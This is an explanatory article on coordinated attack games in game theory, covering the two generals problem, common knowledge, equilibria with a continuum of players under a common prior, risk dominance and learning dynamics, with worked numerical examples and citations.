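# Coordinated attack games with a continuum of players and a common prior: why all-or-nothing and threshold equilibria persist

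## What is a coordinated attack game?

A coordinated attack game is a model from game theory in which each member of a group chooses between a risky action, attacking, and a safe one. Attackers gain only if enough others also attack and conditions are favourable. The players choose at the same time, cannot make binding agreements, and usually do not know the conditions for certain. Economists use these games to study bank runs, speculative attacks on currencies and political uprisings.

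The name comes from a computer science puzzle about two generals and a messenger. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein turned it into a two-player game called the electronic mail game, in which the players do not attack even after a long exchange of confirmations, although attacking together would benefit both. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) adapts Rubinstein's game to a very large population.

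### The generals and the messenger

The computer scientist Jim Gray introduced the coordinated attack problem in 1978. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, describe two divisions of an army camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both divisions attack at the same time they win, and if only one attacks it loses. The generals start with no plan, and neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will. They can communicate only by a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or be captured. On this particular night, he gets through every time. The question is how long the generals need to arrange an attack.

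Two generals who can communicate only through messages that might be lost never manage to coordinate an attack. Suppose General A sends the message "attack at dawn" and it reaches General B. A does not know that it arrived, and since B would not attack without it, A will not attack until he hears back. B sends an acknowledgement, but he does not know whether it reaches A, who will not attack without it. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then he does not know whether B received that message.

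A short proof shows that no such scheme works. Suppose some number of delivered messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the generals attack together or not at all, the receiver must then attack even if that message is lost. One message fewer would therefore be enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. The number cannot be zero either, because B would then have heard nothing of any attack.

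The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses point out that each delivery adds at most one level of this knowledge. After the first delivery, B knows of the plan. After the acknowledgement, A knows that B knows, but B does not yet know that A knows this. A guaranteed joint attack requires every level, and any finite number of deliveries produces only finitely many. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996) state in *Common knowledge revisited* that if messages can always fail, and if the generals stay in camp when they hear nothing, then nobody ever attacks under any procedure that never sends one division out alone.

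Common knowledge can fail even when messages are sure to arrive. Fagin and colleagues also consider a message that is certain to arrive within a nanosecond but carries no record of when it left. The sender and receiver never reach common knowledge that it was sent, because there is no moment when they both learn this together. If they share a clock and the message states when it was sent, they reach common knowledge at the latest time the message could arrive. An announcement to an assembled crowd works for the same reason, but telling each person the same thing in private does not.

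### From the story to a game

The generals want certainty, but most people facing a similar choice would accept good odds. Halpern's *A computer scientist looks at game theory* describes the generals as a team with identical interests, playing against "nature", which controls the messenger. A game theorist keeps nature as the source of uncertainty but gives each player a separate payoff, so the risk of failure can be worth taking.

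In the version by Balbus and colleagues, nature picks one of two states. The favourable state, s = 1, has probability π, and the unfavourable state, s = 0, has probability 1 − π. Each player then chooses to attack (action 1) or to take the safe option (action 0), without seeing the state. Write f for the fraction of players who attack, M for the gain from successful coordination and L for the loss from attacking with too few others, where L is larger than M and both are positive. The payoffs are:

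| State | Payoff from attacking | Payoff from the safe option | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable (s = 1) | Mf − L(1 − f) | 0 | (M + L)f − L |
| Unfavourable (s = 0) | −L(1 − f) | M(1 − f) | −(M + L)(1 − f) |

The last column is the payoff from attacking minus the payoff from the safe option. Suppose M = 2, L = 3 and 80% of the players attack. In the favourable state, an attacker gets 2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 1, and a player who chooses the safe option gets 0. In the unfavourable state, an attacker loses 0.6, and a player who chooses the safe option gets 0.4. Players in the unfavourable state therefore gain from coordinating on the safe option, which pays each of them M if everyone chooses it.

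The tipping fraction is the value of f at which a player is indifferent between the two actions. In the favourable state it equals L/(M + L), which is 0.6 in the example and always more than one half, because L exceeds M. In the unfavourable state it is 1, because attacking is worse than the safe option unless everyone attacks, in which case both actions give a payoff of zero.

In both states the gain from attacking rises with f, a property called strategic complementarity. The generals' story has it too, because marching looks better to A when B is more likely to march.

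A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If both generals know that the enemy is weak, marching together is a Nash equilibrium. Staying in camp together is also one, because a general who marches alone loses the battle. In a game of incomplete information, players do not know everything that affects their payoffs. For example, neither general can be sure how strong the enemy is.

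A signal is what a player privately learns before choosing, and a posterior belief is the probability the player assigns to each state given that signal. Suppose the enemy is weak with probability one half. General A learns from his scouts whether the enemy is weak and sends the messenger to B only if it is, but the messenger fails to get through one time in ten. If the messenger arrives, B is certain that the enemy is weak. If no messenger arrives, B's posterior belief that the enemy is weak is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

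That calculation assumed that both generals start from the same probabilities, one half that the enemy is weak and one in ten that a messenger is lost. This is the assumption of a common prior, a single probability distribution over states and signals from which all players derive their beliefs. Under a common prior, the generals can still disagree about the enemy's strength, but only because they have seen different things.

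A Bayesian equilibrium extends Nash equilibrium to players who receive signals. Each player has a plan that specifies an action for every possible signal, and no player, whatever their signal, expects to do better by deviating while the others keep to their plans. For example, B's plan could be "march if the messenger comes, otherwise stay in camp." Whether this plan is part of an equilibrium depends on what A does and on the size of the gain and the loss.

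### Why a continuum of players?

If one of two generals stays at home, the attacking force is halved, but if one of a million depositors doesn't join a bank run, almost nothing changes. Economists usually treat this tiny effect as zero by assuming a continuum of players, as numerous as the points on a line of length 1. The fraction f is then the length of the part of the line occupied by players who attack. A single point has no length, so no single player can change f. Each player can therefore treat f as fixed, though perhaps unknown, and compare the payoffs from attacking and not attacking at that f.

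A continuum also averages out individual luck. Suppose that in the favourable state each player independently has a 90% chance of hearing good news, and that exactly those who hear it attack. Then f is exactly 0.9. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, say the distinctive implication of an infinite population is that, given the state, one can calculate exactly what proportion of the players will act. If the signals share a source of luck, such as one messenger who rides past the players in turn and may drop out anywhere along the way, f also depends on how far he gets. In either case f is a deterministic function of the state and the signals, so a player can be unsure of f only by being unsure of these or of how the others will respond to them.

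With a continuum of players, independent private signals raise technical problems of measurement. Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2026), in *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games*, avoid these problems by dividing the population into finitely many groups and giving everyone in a group the same signal. Balbus and colleagues describe only how characteristics, beliefs and actions are distributed in the population, without listing individual players.

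The applications explain why economists accept this. In a bank run, the attackers are depositors. Withdrawing early has a cost if the bank survives, but is profitable if the bank is weak and many others withdraw. A trader who sells a currency short profits if the central bank gives up its exchange rate, which depends on its reserves and on how many other traders are selling. Someone who joins an uprising is similarly betting that the regime is weak and the crowd is large. In each case, the total number of attackers affects the outcome, but any one person's choice hardly does. Beliefs can also be self-fulfilling. If depositors expect a run, they withdraw and the bank fails; if they expect calm, they leave their money in and no run occurs. Morris and Shin observe that both sets of beliefs are coherent and that events confirm whichever one people hold, so a theory that stops there cannot predict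 which outcome will occur.

### Large but finite crowds

Real crowds are finite, so conclusions about a continuum are useful only if they hold approximately for large numbers of players. For the most part they do. *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala, 2021), which appeared in 2025 as *Correlated Equilibria in Large Anonymous Bayesian Games*, studies games in which a payoff depends on a player's own action, the distribution of actions and an unknown state. Players may have any pattern of information about the state. If equilibria of the finite games converge to an outcome as the number of players grows and each player's weight shrinks to zero, that outcome is an equilibrium of the continuum game. The proof requires payoffs that vary continuously with the distribution of actions, as those in the table above do because they are linear in f.

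If the players' signals are independent given the state, Koessler and colleagues show that f also converges to a single value in each state as the number of players grows. A bound in their proof implies that, with n players of equal weight, the standard deviation of f is at most 1/(2√n), which is at most five percentage points for a hundred players and half a point for ten thousand.

In the other direction the result is weaker. Every equilibrium of the continuum game is a limit of approximate equilibria of finite games, in which a player may still gain a little by deviating, but this gain vanishes as the population grows. The attack game shows why these equilibria may be only approximate. Suppose n players all attack in a state they know to be unfavourable, and f counts everyone, including the player who is choosing. Each gets zero. A player who switches to the safe option lowers f to 1 −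 1/n and so gets M/n, which is 0.002 for M = 2 and a thousand players. Universal attack is therefore not an exact equilibrium for any finite n, although it is one in the continuum. If f counts only the other players, switching gains nothing for any n. The choice between these definitions seems to be a matter of convention, but it does show that universal attack in an unfavourable state is an equilibrium only because both options give exactly the same payoff.

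Morris and Shin compare finite and infinite populations in a related model of investment. Their model is a global game, in which small private errors in what players observe often leave only one equilibrium. In their simplest example, players invest when their private reading of the economy is above one half, and this cutoff is the same whether there are two players, more than two or a continuum. With more general payoffs, the cutoff depends on the number of players and approaches the continuum value as that number rises.

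### The puzzle

Morris and Shin attribute the multiple equilibria in many economic models to two simplifying assumptions: that economic conditions are common knowledge, and that in equilibrium everyone is certain of what the others will do. The coordinated attack game drops the first assumption, since the players do not know the state. Multiple equilibria persist, although one might expect uncertainty about the state to remove them. Players would then weigh the odds and attack if they were good but not if they were bad, with a dividing line somewhere in between.

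Balbus and colleagues note that when players know only the prior, "everyone attacks" and "nobody attacks" are both equilibria at every value of π from 0 to 1. Everyone may therefore choose the safe option even when favourable conditions are almost certain, or attack even when such conditions are extremely unlikely.

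## Which outcomes are equilibria, and how does the prior probability of the favourable state matter?

"Everyone attacks" and "nobody attacks" are equilibria at every π because a player's gain from attacking depends more on what the other players do than on the prior. Moving from certainty of the unfavourable state to certainty of the favourable one raises the gain by exactly M, whatever the others do, while moving from nobody attacking to everybody attacking raises it by M + L. The prior therefore affects how many attackers a player needs to expect before joining them, but it never determines the choice by itself.

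### If the players know the state

The gain from attacking is −(M + L)(1 − f) in the unfavourable state and (M + L)f − L in the favourable one, where 1 − f is the share of players who stay out. The second expression equals M − (M + L)(1 − f), so for any given f the gain is M higher in the favourable state. In both states, the gain falls at rate M + L as the share who stay out rises.

If everyone attacks in the favourable state, each player gets M, and a player who switched to the safe option would get nothing. If nobody attacks, everyone gets nothing, and a lone attacker would lose L. Both outcomes are strict equilibria, meaning that anyone who deviates ends up worse off. Balbus and colleagues call universal attack the greatest equilibrium and universal safety the least, because every other equilibrium lies between them.

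In the favourable state, the game is a version of the stag hunt, in which hunters either pursue a stag together or catch hares alone. The hare is a sure reward, while the stag is worth more when more hunters take part. Adding L to every payoff and dividing by M + L turns attacking into a stag worth f and the safe option into a hare worth L/(M + L). Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, use a bet to illustrate the difficulty of coordinating. You win $10,000 if another person, whom you cannot contact, accepts a similar bet, and lose $90,000 if that person declines. They believe many people would hesitate even if the two could talk beforehand. With M = 10,000 and L = 90,000, accepting makes sense only if you think the other person is at least 90% likely to accept.

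In the unfavourable state, "nobody attacks" is again a strict equilibrium because each player gets M and a lone attacker would lose L. "Everyone attacks" is an equilibrium only because attacking and the safe option give the same payoff at f = 1. Attacking is therefore weakly dominated, meaning it is never better than the safe option and sometimes worse.

*Robust perfect equilibrium in large games* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) describes a traffic problem with the same weakness. Drivers choose between a highway that always takes half an hour and a narrow road that takes half an hour if at most half the drivers use it, and longer otherwise. An even split is a Nash equilibrium, although the narrow road is never faster and may be slower. Chen and colleagues see little reason for anyone to take it. They propose that each player's choice should remain a best reply when the player assigns a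 small probability to every other distribution of actions. Universal attack in the unfavourable state fails this test because f can only be lower than the player expects.

In an older test by the game theorist Reinhard Selten, each player chooses the wrong action with a small probability. The even split of drivers passes this test because mistakes in the two directions can cancel out. Universal attack fails it because mistakes can only reduce the share of players who attack. If everyone means to attack but one player in a thousand mistakenly doesn't, f is 0.999 and the safe option is better by 0.001(M + L).

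Evolutionary models support the same conclusion. In *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, Bukowski and Miękisz (2018) classify three-player games with two actions and study them under the replicator dynamics, in which an action spreads when its payoff is above the average. With three players and f counted over the other two, the unfavourable state belongs to a class in which one equilibrium holds only because the two actions give equal payoffs, and that equilibrium is unstable. The population moves to the other equilibrium, here "nobody attacks", from every starting point at which both actions are present.

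In a continuum, play moves away from universal attack very slowly at first. Under the replicator dynamics, f falls at the rate (M + L)f(1 − f)², which is tiny when f is near 1 because few players use the safe option and its payoff is only slightly higher than that of attacking. With M = 1 and L = 2, f takes about 3.4 units of time to fall from 90% to 50%, but about 34 units to fall from 99% to 50%.

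### If nobody observes the state

In Rubinstein (1989), *The Electronic Mail Game*, two players face one of two coordination games and only one of them learns which. Suppose that nobody learns it. Each player then weights the gains in the two states by their probabilities:

π[M − (M + L)(1 − f)] + (1 − π)[−(M + L)(1 − f)] = πM − (M + L)(1 − f).

If everyone else attacks, f = 1 and the expected gain is πM, which is never negative. If nobody else attacks, f = 0 and the expected gain is −L − (1 − π)M, which is always negative. Everyone attacking and nobody attacking are therefore both equilibria for every π from 0 to 1, and they remain equilibria when players receive private signals about the state.

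At the upper end of the range, this happens because a lone attacker loses L in either state. With M = 1, L = 2 and π = 0.99, a player who expects nobody else to attack gives up 2.01 by attacking, and only 0.01 of that comes from the chance that conditions are unfavourable.

When the prior probability of the favourable state is low, universal attack remains an equilibrium because a player loses nothing by attacking when everyone else does, even if the state is unfavourable. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of M is then enough to justify attacking.

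The second argument depends heavily on the payoff table. Suppose that each attacker also lost a small amount c in the unfavourable state, however many others attacked. The expected gain at f = 1 would be πM − (1 − π)c, and universal attack would be an equilibrium only if π were at least c/(M + c). For M = 1 and c = 0.1, this is about 9%. The "nobody attacks" equilibrium depends much less on the exact payoffs, because a lone attacker is worse off by at least L at every π.

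Even without such a cost, universal attack at a low π requires great confidence that the other players will attack. A player still prefers to attack if the share of others they expect to stay out is below πM/(M + L). With M = 1 and L = 2, this limit is about 17% when π is one half but only 1% when π is 0.03. The limit reaches zero only at π = 0, so universal attack passes the test that Chen and colleagues propose at any π above zero.

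### The third equilibrium

Setting the expected gain to zero gives the tipping fraction:

f = 1 − πM/(M + L).

When exactly this fraction attacks, every player is indifferent, so this is a third equilibrium. It lies strictly between the extremes when π is above zero and coincides with universal attack at π = 0. There are no other equilibria, because at any other value of f between 0 and 1 some players would want to switch. Balbus and colleagues list just the two extremes because they count only equilibria in which players with the same information take the same action.

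The population can reach the third equilibrium in two ways. Identical players may split, with some attacking and others staying out, or each player may choose at random. With M = 1, L = 2 and π = 1/2, the tipping fraction is 5/6, so each player could roll a die and stay out on a six. In a continuum, exactly one sixth then stay out. Chen and colleagues use the same device in a traffic game with three roads, where one sixth of the drivers take a shortcut in an equilibrium. By rolling a die, the drivers avoid having to agree on who goes where, and no driver regrets the result.

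Unlike the traffic equilibrium, the attack equilibrium does not correct itself. If too many drivers take the shortcut, it slows down and some leave. If too many players attack, attacking becomes more attractive and more players join. In the example with a tipping fraction of 5/6, suppose players choose their best reply to the most recent f. At f = 0.9 the expected gain is 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.2, so players who reconsider will attack, and f rises to 1. At f = 0.8 the expected gain is 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = −0.1, and f falls to 0.

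Bukowski and Miękisz find this pattern throughout their class of three-player coordination games, where a mixed equilibrium is unstable whenever it separates two stable equilibria in which everyone acts alike. The argument against such an equilibrium is that play does not return to it after a disturbance. The test for small errors about f does not exclude it, because a player who is indifferent at the tipping fraction can remain indifferent if the possible errors balance out.

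This outcome is also bad for the players. Both actions give the same expected payoff there, so everyone expects the payoff of the safe option, (1 − π)M(1 − f), or π(1 − π)M²/(M + L). With M = 1, L = 2 and π = 1/2, this is 1/12, compared with 1/2 at either extreme. Players who stay out miss part of the gain from a joint attack, and players who attack incur losses because others have stayed out.

The tipping fraction falls as π rises because a better chance of M makes up for more players staying out. Each ten-point increase in π raises the expected gain by 0.1M, so the share staying out can grow by 0.1M/(M + L) before a player becomes indifferent. With M = 1 and L = 2, that is about 3.3 percentage points.

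The tipping fraction is more useful as a boundary than as a forecast, since as a forecast it would mean that better odds lead to fewer attackers, which makes little sense. From any starting point above it, best replies lead to universal attack, and from any starting point below it, to universal safety. The range that leads to universal attack has width πM/(M + L), which grows steadily with π but, when L exceeds M, stays below one half even if the favourable state is certain.

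### Which extreme is better for the players?

The payoffs at the two extremes depend on π, but their positions do not. If everyone attacks, each player gets M in the favourable state and zero in the unfavourable one, so the expected payoff is πM. If nobody attacks, each player gets zero in the favourable state and M in the unfavourable one, so the expected payoff is (1 − π)M. These expected payoffs are equal at π = 1/2.

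*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) defines an equilibrium as payoff-dominant if every player is better off in it than in the other equilibrium. Universal attack is therefore payoff-dominant when π is above one half, and universal safety is when π is below it. The loss L doesn't affect this comparison, because nobody suffers it when all players act alike. At π = 0.9 and M = 1, each player gets 0.1 if everyone stays out and 0.9 if everyone attacks.

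If the players could meet, they would presumably agree on the better equilibrium. The economist Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining suggests that they should then reach it without meeting, since each can foresee what they would agree on. Van Damme and Carlsson find this unconvincing because, in their view, it comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one person, when the theory is supposed to explain individual choices.

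Payoff dominance can also change without any change in players' incentives. Subtracting the expected amount (1 − π)M(1 − f) from the payoff of both actions leaves the gain from attacking unchanged, because one player's choice cannot affect f. All three equilibria therefore remain. But "nobody attacks" now gives a payoff of zero, and universal attack is payoff-dominant at every π above zero. The crossing at one half thus comes from benefits that depend on what the rest of the population does, which an individual has no reason to consider when deciding whether to attack.

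Morris and Shin make a similar change to a two-player investment game by paying each player a small amount whenever the other invests. This leaves best replies unchanged, but a player who does not intend to invest now wants the other to invest, so neither can take the other's encouragement at face value. Even if the players can communicate, they may therefore not reach the better equilibrium.

### Risk dominance and the Laplacian action

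The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced a second criterion, risk dominance, in their 1988 theory of equilibrium selection. It selects the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. They put payoff dominance first where the two criteria conflict, although van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew the justification for this was questionable. Harsanyi later gave priority to risk dominance.

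The criterion is easiest to apply if players meet in random pairs. Because the payoffs in the attack game are linear in f, an attacker in a crowd where 80% attack has the same expected payoff as an attacker matched with one player who attacks with probability 0.8. Averaged over the two states, the payoffs to a player in such a pair are:

| Own action | Other player attacks | Other player takes the safe option |
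|---|---|---|
| Attack | πM | −L |
| Safe option | 0 | (1 − π)M |

For a symmetric game, risk dominance compares what a player would lose by deviating from each equilibrium. Leaving universal attack costs πM, and leaving universal safety costs L + (1 − π)M. Attacking is risk-dominant if the first loss is larger, which requires

π > (M + L)/(2M).

If L exceeds M, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so no prior is high enough. The equilibrium in which nobody attacks is risk-dominant even when players are certain that the state is favourable.

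The Laplacian action leads to the same condition. Morris and Shin define it as the best reply of a player who considers every value of f between 0 and 1 equally likely. It is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who recommended assigning equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Under this belief the average value of 1 − f is one half, so the expected gain from attacking is πM − (M + L)/2. This gain is positive exactly when π exceeds (M + L)/(2M), that is, when the tipping fraction is below one half.

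In Morris and Shin's investment game, the gain from investing is θ + f − 1, where θ measures economic conditions and f is the share of players who invest. Dividing the expected gain from attacking by M + L gives the same formula, with θ = πM/(M + L). In the investment game, a player would invest regardless of what others do if θ were above 1, and would never invest if θ were below 0. In the attack game, θ always lies between 0 and M/(M + L), so no prior puts it in either region. Investing becomes Laplacian at θ = 1/2, but θ cannot reach that value in the attack game when L exceeds M.

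The table gives the results for two pairs of payoffs. The first has L above M, as Balbus and colleagues assume, and the second has L below M. The last column is the expected gain from attacking when every f is equally likely.

| M and L | π | Tipping fraction | Payoff if everyone attacks | Payoff if nobody attacks | Average gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = 1, L = 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
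| M = 1, L = 2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| M = 1, L = 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| M = 3, L = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| M = 3, L = 1 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| M = 3, L = 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| M = 3, L = 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With M = 1 and L = 2, the players would be better off attacking together whenever π is above one half, but the safe option is Laplacian at every π. With M = 3 and L = 1, attacking becomes Laplacian once π is above two thirds, so the two criteria disagree only when π is between one half and two thirds. At π = 0.6, for example, players expect 1.8 each if everyone attacks and 1.2 if everyone plays safe, but a player with no idea what the others will do expects to get 0.2 less by attacking than by playing safe.

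### Does the choice of criterion matter?

Harsanyi and Selten derive risk dominance from assumptions about how players form their expectations. Each player initially believes that the others will either all attack or all stay out. An observer does not know what probability the player assigns to the others all attacking, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible.

Suppose the tipping fraction is 2/3. A player attacks if the probability he gives to the others attacking is above 2/3, so the observer predicts that one third of the players will attack. Once the players adopt this prediction, every player's best reply is the safe option, because one third is below the tipping fraction. If the tipping fraction were 1/4, the observer would predict that three quarters of the players will attack, and everyone would then attack.

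This is one of four selection rules that van Damme and Carlsson compare in the stag hunt. Werner Güth's rule uses only the losses from deviating in a two-player version of the game. A third rule, by Güth and Kalkofen, is based on what a player should do if each of the others tosses a fair coin. In the fourth, players observe the value of the hare with a small error, and the result is the Laplacian action. The four rules generally differ when there are more than two hunters.

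In the attack game with a continuum of players, the four rules select the same equilibrium because the gain from attacking is linear in f, the fraction of players who attack. Everyone attacks if the tipping fraction is below one half, and everyone plays safe if it is above. The rules can select different equilibria if the stag is worth f² instead of f. In the limit of many hunters, Güth's rule then selects the hare if it is worth more than 0.5, Harsanyi and Selten's if more than 0.38, the small-error rule if more than 0.33 and the coin-toss rule if more than 0.25.

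Bukowski and Miękisz also find that linearity matters. When the gain is linear, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points from which the population moves to that equilibrium. In one of their nonlinear examples, the gain from the first action is 4 if both other players choose it, −1 if one does and −3 if neither does. The first action is risk-dominant, but only about 46% of starting points lead to it.

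Linear payoffs are a strong assumption for many situations the model represents. A bank or a government may fall once a critical number of people have acted, and further participants then add little. Suppose that in the favourable state each attacker's payoff is 1 if at least 20% of the players join and −2 if fewer do. A player who considers every f equally likely would expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from attacking. Attacking is then Laplacian when π = 1, even though L is twice M. The conclusion that no prior makes attacking Laplacian when L exceeds M therefore holds for the payoffs of Balbus and colleagues, but not for coordinated attacks in general.

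### Learning, mistakes and attitudes to risk

Risk dominance also predicts where a population ends up if its members learn by trial and error. In the model of Mohammadi and colleagues, one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders, usually picking the best reply to the current population but occasionally making a mistake. These mistakes mean the population can eventually leave any equilibrium, so the prediction is about where it spends most of its time when mistakes are rare.

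With 100 players, M = 1, L = 2 and π = 1, the tipping fraction is 2/3. If nobody is attacking, 67 players must attack by mistake before attacking becomes the best reply, whereas if everyone is attacking, 34 mistakes make the safe option better. As mistakes become rarer, 67 of them become far less likely than 34, so in the long run the population almost always stays out. This happens even though everyone knows that conditions are favourable and that universal attack would give each player a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

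Mohammadi and colleagues also consider a rule under which players are less likely to make mistakes that reduce their payoff more. An equilibrium is then harder to leave when players must give up more total payoff on the way to the tipping fraction. Divided by the population size, this total is 2/3 on the way up from universal safety and 1/6 on the way down from universal attack. The difference, 1/2, equals the average loss from attacking in the table above, so this rule reproduces the Laplacian test.

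These results assume that players care only about their average payoff. Mohammadi and colleagues instead let players value an uncertain payoff R at (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], where E is the average over possible outcomes. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes and a negative β to bad ones. In the example with M = 1, L = 2 and π = 1, the tipping fraction falls as β rises. It reaches one half at a β of about 0.48, where a player is indifferent between the safe option and an even chance of winning 1 or losing 2. When β is higher, the population spends most of its time attacking.

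When π is at most one half, players' attitudes to risk don't affect the result. Staying out together gives them at least as high a payoff as attacking together, and the worst outcome from staying out is 0, compared with −L from attacking. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium with both advantages prevails in the long run whatever the players' attitude to risk. When π is above one half, attacking together has the higher payoff but staying out still has the better worst outcome, and enough appetite for risk can lead the population to attack.

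Their players meet in pairs and face risk because they do not know whom they will meet. In a large crowd, a player who knows both f and the state faces no such risk, since the payoff from attacking is certain. The effect of risk-seeking therefore applies to pairwise meetings. In a single large attack, attitudes to risk matter only if players are unsure of the state or of f.

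## Why do the two extreme equilibria survive whatever the players learn?

After receiving private signals, players no longer all assign the same probability π to the favourable state. Each player's posterior probability, b, can be anything from 0 to 1. "Always attack" and "never attack" remain equilibria because each is a best reply to itself at every b.

### One belief at a time

For a player with belief b who expects a fraction f of the others to attack, the expected gain from attacking is the same as without signals, but with b in place of π:

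bM − (M + L)(1 − f).

A player who is unsure of f uses its expected value instead. This works even if f tends to be higher in the favourable state, because that state adds M to the gain whatever the value of f.

As before, the gain from attacking is never negative if everyone else attacks (bM) and always negative if nobody else does (bM − (M + L)). So whatever a player has learned, attacking is a best response if they expect everyone else to attack, and staying out is the only best response if they expect nobody else to.

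Suppose M = 1 and L = 2, and the players have General B's information. They are certain that the enemy is weak if the messenger arrives, and about 9% sure if he doesn't. If everyone else attacks, a player gains by attacking whether or not the messenger arrives, by 1 if he does and 0.09 if he doesn't. If nobody else attacks, a player loses by attacking in both cases, by 2 if the messenger arrives and 2.91 if he doesn't.

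In most games with private information, a player must also consider what the others have learned, because their actions depend on it. In these two equilibria, the others do the same thing whatever they have learned, so a player can ignore their signals.

The argument also works without a common prior, because it uses only each player's own b, whatever prior it comes from. Suppose half the players think the favourable state has probability 0.9, the other half think 0.1, and the disagreement is common knowledge. Players expect to gain 0.9 or 0.1 from joining a universal attack and to lose 2.1 or 2.9 from attacking alone, so both equilibria remain.

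"Always attack" still depends on the exact tie between the two actions in the unfavourable state, and signals make it more fragile. If attackers in that state also lose a small amount c, b must be at least c/(M + c) after every signal, including the worst, whereas without signals it is enough for π to reach that level. A player who learns for certain that the state is unfavourable will stay out however small c is, and the others must then account for that player's absence when deciding whether to attack.

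### Putting strategies in order

To find the extreme equilibria when they are not simply "always" and "never", economists use lattice theory, the mathematics of certain ordered sets.

A strategy in the attack game amounts to a list of the signals on which a player attacks, and one strategy is higher than another if its list contains the other's. Suppose a signal can be bad, middling or good. Then "attack on middling or good" is higher than "attack only on good", but "attack only on good" and "attack only on bad" are not ranked. Those two still have a join, the lowest strategy above both, which is "attack on good or bad". They also have a meet, the highest strategy below both, which is "never attack". A lattice is an ordered set in which every pair has a join and a meet, and it is complete if every collection has them, even an infinite one.

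The theory makes two assumptions about payoffs. The first is that a player's payoff u is supermodular in the player's own action, which means that for any two actions x and y,

u(x) + u(y) ≤ u(meet of x and y) + u(join of x and y).

This condition matters when an action has several parts, such as a firm's price and its advertising, and it requires those parts to reinforce each other. With two actions it always holds with equality, because the join of "attack" and "safe" is "attack" and their meet is "safe".

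The payoffs must also have increasing differences, meaning that the gain from moving to a higher action must not fall when others move to higher actions. With two actions, this is strategic complementarity, which the attack game has. A game with private information has these properties if they hold for every realisation of the players' information (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024, *Strategic complementarity in games*).

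### Best replies from the top and from the bottom

In 1979 Donald Topkis showed that games of this kind have a greatest and a least equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, find them by repeating best replies. To find the greatest, they start with everyone attacking on every signal and let the players respond, with indifferent players continuing to attack. If some players stop attacking, attacking becomes less attractive, so nobody who stopped wants to resume, and others may stop too. The set of signals on which players attack can therefore only shrink, and it settles at a strategy that is a best reply to itself.

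No equilibrium is higher than this one. In any equilibrium, players attack no more than in the starting position, so their best replies are no higher than the best replies to the starting position, and the same comparison holds at every later step. If the procedure instead starts with nobody attacking, and indifferent players stay out, it moves up to the least equilibrium.

The following example has M = 1, L = 2, π = 1/2 and a cost c of 0.1. Players receive their signals independently given the state.

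| Signal | Share of players in the favourable state | Share of players in the unfavourable state | Belief b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Middling | 20% | 40% | 1/3 |
| Good | 80% | 10% | 8/9 |

If everyone attacks, players with a bad signal lose 0.1 by joining in, so they drop out. Players with a middling signal would join a universal attack, but they expect a third of the population to have a bad signal and stay out. They would now lose about 0.73 by attacking, so they drop out too. Players with a good signal then expect 28% of the population to stay out, but they still gain about 0.04 by attacking, so the process stops and the greatest equilibrium is "attack only on a good signal". If nobody attacks, no player wants to start, so the least equilibrium is "never attack".

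Without the cost, players with a bad signal are indifferent when everyone attacks. They continue to attack, so the greatest equilibrium is "always attack". In this example, universal attack is an equilibrium only because of this indifference, since any cost between 0 and 0.5 makes the greatest equilibrium "attack only on a good signal".

Milgrom and Roberts prove that all rationalizable strategies lie between the greatest and least equilibria. If attacking is not worthwhile when the most people attack, it is not worthwhile when fewer do, so each step down from the top deletes an action that no rational player would take. Equilibria in which players randomise or coordinate on a shared random signal also lie between the two extremes, and a large class of learning processes eventually stays within these bounds.

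This result is less informative when the limits are further apart. Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that the highest and lowest strategies may be equilibria, in which case the bounds exclude no strategies. This happens in the attack game without the cost. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, also warns that the process can get stuck at the ends of the strategy space, and says economists may add assumptions about payoffs there to prevent this.

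*Network Threshold Games* by Langtry, Taylor and Zhang (2024) applies the procedure to people who respond only to their contacts in a network. If we repeatedly remove everyone who would not act even if all their remaining contacts did, the people left are the participants in the greatest equilibrium. When everyone benefits from others acting, Langtry and colleagues associate this equilibrium with the absence of coordination failure and the least equilibrium with coordination problems at their worst. That interpretation doesn't carry over to the unfavourable state of the attack game, where players who stay out want others to stay out too.

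### When signals can be ranked

The greatest equilibrium in the example is a threshold equilibrium, which follows from a general result. In *Monotone equilibria in Bayesian games of strategic complementarities*, Van Zandt and Vives (2007) prove that in games with strategic complementarities, players take higher actions after higher signals in both the greatest and least equilibria if two conditions hold. A higher signal must not make the higher action less attractive when the others' actions are fixed, and it must lead a player to expect the others to have higher signals.

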